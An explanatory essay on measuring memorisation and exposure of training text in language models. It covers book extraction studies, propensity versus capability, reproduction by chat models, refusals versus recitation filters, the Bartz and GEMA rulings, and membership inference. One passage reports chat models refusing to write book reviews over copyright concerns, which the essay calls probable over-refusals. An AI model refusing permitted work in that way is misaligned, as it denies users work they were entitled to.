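A correct table would be much better evidence. Suppose a model that had never seen the table had a 30% chance of guessing each month's rate, given the months before it. Its chance of getting all twelve right would be 0.3¹², or about one in two million. But a correct table wouldn't show which document the model learned it from, because news sites and data services may have copied it.

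### How much do models memorise of the books they train on?

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, looked for memorised text in 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that the developers of several of these models had used for training.

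They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens. For each passage, they calculated the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would continue with exactly the next 50:

*p* = ∏ P(token *t* | all earlier tokens), for *t* = 51 to 100

Such a product is usually tiny. Even a model that gave every token a probability of 90% would have a *p* of only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if *p* was at least 0.1%, or one success in about a thousand attempts. In this test, the researchers supply the whole passage and read off the probabilities. The model doesn't write a response, so it can't decline.

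The table shows how much of two novels the memorised passages covered at two stricter thresholds. *Harry Potter* here is the first book in the series, and *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its use of books.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, *p* ≥ 1% | *Harry Potter*, *p* ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, *p* ≥ 1% | *Sandman Slim*, *p* ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
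| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models in the table were trained on Books3, which contains both *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*, so each model was exposed to both novels. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that it could regenerate nearly the whole book in one continuous run. By the same measure, it had memorised almost none of *Sandman Slim*, and Pythia had memorised almost none of either.

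An author can't infer much about one book from a model's low average rate of memorisation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but it had memorised all of George Orwell's *1984*, at least in pieces.

Cooper and colleagues also checked their method for false positives. They ran it on books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training data ended, and found only copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The method flagged four short passages, all famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had probably memorised these from other sources. So a model can memorise a passage without being trained on the book in which a tester finds it.

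A low score doesn't prove that the rest of a book left no trace. When the researchers gave Llama longer openings, up to 800 tokens, more passages crossed the threshold. They describe their results as a lower bound. They studied only models that continue a text, because the method suits these better than chatbots.

The length of the text matters a good deal. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), by several of the same researchers, examined how often a model produces text it never trained on. According to a summary by Barmina and colleagues, OLMo 2 32B produced 10-token continuations from outside its training data about 24% as often as ones from inside it. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.02% for text outside the training data and 0.74% for text inside it. A sentence with one inflation rate is closer to 10 tokens than to 50, which is another reason to ask for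 a table rather than a single figure.

### What models reproduce without a push

The experiments on books measure a capability, because the researchers chose prompts that were likely to bring out memorised text. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) also measured propensity, which is how much training text a model reproduces when nothing in the prompt is meant to elicit it. They call their framework PROPME.

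It needs models whose complete training data are public, because the researchers search the data for every piece of text the model generates. They used three:

- Comma, with 7 billion parameters, trained on openly licensed English text called Common Pile.
- DFM Decoder, a version of Comma with further training on a mixture of two-thirds Danish text, from a collection called Dynaword, and one-third Common Pile.
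- OLMo 3, with 32 billion parameters, trained on Dolma 3, a collection of about 6 trillion tokens.

Each model generated text in five settings. It received no prompt in the first, one common word such as "The" in the second, and an everyday sentence written by volunteers in the third. In the fourth, it received a sentence close in subject and style to the training data but from a source the model had not seen. The researchers removed any of these sentences that occurred in the training data. In the fifth setting, the capability test, the model received the first 50 tokens of a training document.

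The table shows how often the generated text contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data, leaving out repetitive loops.

| Model and collection searched | No prompt | One word | Everyday sentence | Similar sentence | Opening of a training document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
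| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

To compare the two kinds of setting, Barmina and colleagues use a propensity score:

PM = *f*ₚ / (*f*ₚ + *f*꜀)

Here *f*ₚ is the rate in an ordinary setting and *f*꜀ is the rate in the capability test. A score of 0.5 means the rates are equal, and a lower score means the model reproduces more when given the opening of a training document. For OLMo 3 with everyday sentences, the score is about 0.8 / (0.8 + 9.0), or 0.08. With no prompt, the score is 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82.

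The score can mislead on its own, since a model gets 0.5 whether both its rates are 0.1% or both are 40%. Barmina and colleagues therefore advise reporting both rates beside it. The high rates without a prompt are also less alarming than they seem. Of the 100 OLMo 3 matches the researchers inspected in that setting, 72 were code or coding exercises, and much of Comma's matching text was software licences and other boilerplate. Hardly anyone uses a model with no prompt, so the rates for ordinary sentences are probably a better guide to everyday use.

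One of their less prominent results matters most for declines. In the last setting, each model had seen the document and received its exact opening, but it reproduced the next 50 tokens correctly in only 1.0% to 2.2% of attempts. Most of the long matches in that column came from other documents. So when a model fails to continue a given document, this hardly changes the odds that the document was in its training data. Suppose a tester starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it was. If the model would fail 97.8% of the time with a document it had seen and 100% of the time with one it hadn't, one failure changes that chance to

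(0.978 × 0.5) / (0.978 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 49.4%

These models were not reticent. If a chatbot also declines such requests whether or not it has seen the document, a decline shows even less about whether the document was in its training data.

PROPME separates capability from propensity, but none of its three models was instruction-tuned, so it doesn't measure the effect of tuning. Barmina and colleagues say that later training could raise or lower the propensity to reproduce text. They left out prompts that mention a document's title or author without quoting it, although most people would ask for a table that way. A useful next step would be to give the base and chat versions of one model the same requests for documents known to be in the training data, and to count declines separately from failed attempts.

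### Chat models in ordinary use

The closest evidence for chat models comes from Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They gave versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini ordinary writing tasks, such as a travel blog post about Rwanda or a tutorial on setting up a web server. These models' training data are not public, so the researchers compared the responses with a 10-terabyte snapshot of the web.

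On average, 7% to 15% of each model's text belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word in the snapshot. For encyclopedia articles, the average was over 27%. Many of these strings were stock phrases that anyone might write, but chance does not explain all of the overlap. When the models wrote news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before their knowledge cutoff as for later ones. About 2.5% of responses contained a match of 100 characters, but only about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus once reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes.

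A system prompt that discouraged copying lowered the average overlap for Llama 3.1 from about 16% to about 6%. The model had memorised as much as before but reproduced less of it. Even with this prompt, models sometimes copied strings of 600 to 700 characters.

Aerni and colleagues removed refusals before calculating these rates, including cases where a model declined to write a book review because of copyright concerns. These were probably over-refusals, since a review doesn't require copying the book. The model seems to have reacted to the kind of request, so these refusals don't show whether the book was in the training data.

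Refusals over privacy are also weak evidence about the training data. A chatbot trained to protect private people should refuse to give someone's home address whether the address appeared on a thousand web pages or on none. A refusal also doesn't show that the text can't be extracted. Aerni and colleagues note that researchers have obtained memorised text from production models trained not to give it.

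### Refusals by the model and stops by a filter

DeepSeek's app probably used a filter to remove answers on sensitive subjects, and other services use filters to block text that matches existing sources. Google's Gemini API returns a code with each response to show why the text ended. Google's documentation lists "STOP" for a natural stopping point and "RECITATION" for content flagged "for recitation reasons", which Google Cloud describes as a response flagged for "unauthorized citations". Aerni and colleagues received the recitation code from Gemini 1.5 in some of their tests, and they also saw OpenAI's models occasionally stop in mid-sentence.

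A model that writes "I can't reproduce that table" and ends normally has declined. If the response ends with the code "RECITATION", the model had started to produce something and the filter stopped it. The user gets no table in either case, but only the filter's intervention is evidence that the model was producing text close to an existing source. A person using a chatbot through an app may never see the code and could easily confuse the two.

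A recitation error is also weak evidence of memorisation if the text was in the prompt. In *RECITATION just started out the blue*, a post on Google's developer forum, Martin_Phee described using Gemini to extract content from documents freely available on the US Food and Drug Administration's website. After about 24,000 files, he suddenly received many recitation errors, and the source listed was a patent application he wasn't using. In 2026 another user, Daniel, had similar trouble with legal documents and asked whether putting long passages in the prompt made these errors more likely. Both users had supplied the documents, so the model could have copied the text without having memorised any of it. A tester who wants to use a recitation code as evidence therefore has to keep the text out of the prompt.

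Filters miss some copied text, according to Aerni and colleagues, so the absence of a recitation code likewise doesn't show that a response is original.

### How two courts treated the difference

In copyright law, whether a model stores a text is also a separate question from whether users ever receive it. Two courts reached very different results in 2025, partly because they had different evidence about outputs.

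In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three American authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) assumed, but did not find, that each fully trained model had memorised their works almost word for word, as the authors claimed. Anthropic had asked for a decision before trial, so it had to win even if the judge drew factual inferences in the authors' favour.

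The judge, William Alsup, then distinguished the model from the service, in which Anthropic had added software to filter the model's inputs and outputs. The authors did not claim that Claude had given users an infringing copy. Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, and so did not need the authors' permission, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use. Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) explains that the absence of copies in Claude's output also counted in Anthropic's favour when Alsup considered the market for the books.

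The assumption about memorisation was probably too broad. Most of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested had memorised little of most books, though Claude was not among them. Still, the judge did not treat output without copied text as proof that the model contained no copies.

In Germany, GEMA, which manages rights for composers, songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the lyrics were in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Without using web search, GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and it gave them altered versions.

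The court compared these versions with the originals and concluded that the models had memorised the songs. PwC's *LG München* reports that the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. The court also held that memorisation counts as copying under German law, even if the lyrics exist in the model only as parameters.

| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *GEMA v. OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
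| Exposure | Anthropic trained on the authors' books | OpenAI trained on the lyrics |
| Memorisation | The judge assumed it | The court inferred it from the output |
| Reproduction for users | The authors did not allege any | ChatGPT gave altered versions of the lyrics |
| Result | Training was fair use, but the pirated library was not | The copies in the models and in the output both infringed copyright |

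The Munich court issued one order against copies in the models and another against copies in the output. An output filter could help OpenAI comply with the second order but would leave the memorised lyrics in the parameters. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* suggests that compliance could require licences or retraining as well as filters.

The court also held OpenAI responsible for the output because the lawyers had asked simple questions, but said that a user who provoked the model into copying could be responsible instead. This is close to the distinction between what a model can do (capability) and what it tends to do (propensity).

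The German ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, and MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question* predicted that the appeal would depend on whether memorisation is copying. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, an online case summary, still listed the appeal as pending in September 2026. The Munich court pointed to C-250/25, a Hungarian case in which the EU's Court of Justice was to clarify similar questions. That case was also pending when the European Audiovisual Observatory reported on the Munich judgment.

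Neither court had to decide what a refusal proves. If ChatGPT had declined to give the lyrics, GEMA would have had no output to compare, but the models might still have memorised the songs. Evidence that a model has copied text also needs checking. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* warns that people who cite memorisation research in lawsuits don't always check whether their evidence came from a valid procedure or supports a claim as strong as theirs.

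### Tests that need no reproduction

Some tests check for exposure or memorisation without asking the model to write out the text, so researchers can still investigate after a model refuses to copy it.

In a recognition test, the tester shows the model an exact passage from a book along with three paraphrases, and asks which is the original. With 100 passages, blind guessing would get 40 or more right less than once in a thousand tests. But the model may pick the original because it reads better than the paraphrases, so the tester needs to repeat the test with similar books published after the model's training data ended and see whether the score falls. With a table of inflation rates, the wrong options have to be as plausible as the real one, or a model that knows roughly how prices moved can find the right table by elimination. Forcing the model to choose a letter also helps overcome its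 reticence, as it did for hazardous questions.

Membership inference uses the model's probabilities instead of its answers. The tester supplies the text and measures how predictable the model finds it, usually as the average loss per token:

loss = −(1/*n*) Σ log P(token *t* | all earlier tokens)

Here *n* is the number of tokens. A low loss may mean that the text was in the training data or that it is easy to predict. Statistical bulletins use nearly the same sentences every month, so a model trained on every edition except February 2021 would probably still have a low loss on that one. Testers usually set the threshold using texts known to be inside or outside the training data. If the texts outside it are all newer, the test may be detecting when a text was written rather than whether the model was trained on it.

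Barmina and colleagues say the reliability of membership inference on language models is debated. The Munich court's summary of the facts makes a stronger claim about a related problem, stating that researchers can combine several such measures to tell whether an output contains memorised text, even without access to the training data. Extremely high probabilities over long passages, like those in *Harry Potter*, support the conclusion that a text was memorised, but a low loss on a short, formulaic text is much weaker evidence.

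Benchmark makers sometimes put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file, mainly so that developers can find and remove the files before training. If a model can complete the string, it must have learned it from somewhere, since nobody could guess it, but the source may have been a web page that quoted the string without the benchmark's questions. If the model can't complete the string, that proves little, because it may not have memorised it, may decline to repeat it, or may have trained on copies of the questions without the marker. Marker strings also only help if someone added them before the developer collected the text, so they are no use for old statistical tables.

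The most direct test of exposure is to search the training data. Barmina and colleagues built a tool for this and checked it on 360 pieces of text from their three collections. It found the exact text every time and retrieved the original document for 357. The other three occurred in more than ten documents, and the tool retrieves at most ten for each match. The search doesn't use the model's responses, so reticence cannot affect it.

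An exact search of the training data for a table could miss some copies, because the same table can appear as a spreadsheet, a web page or a paragraph. A search for "0.7%" alone would return a huge number of irrelevant documents. A match also shows only that the model was exposed to the text. A model may memorise almost nothing of a book it trained on, as happened with *Sandman Slim*.

Searching training data also takes considerable computing resources. Preparing Dolma 3 for searching took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time and produced an index of 52 terabytes. For most commercial models, the bigger obstacle is that the developer keeps the training data private, so outsiders can't search it. In *Bartz*, the evidence that Anthropic had copied the authors' books came from the company's own file collections, where an expert counted the copies of each title, not from anything Claude wrote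 or declined to write.
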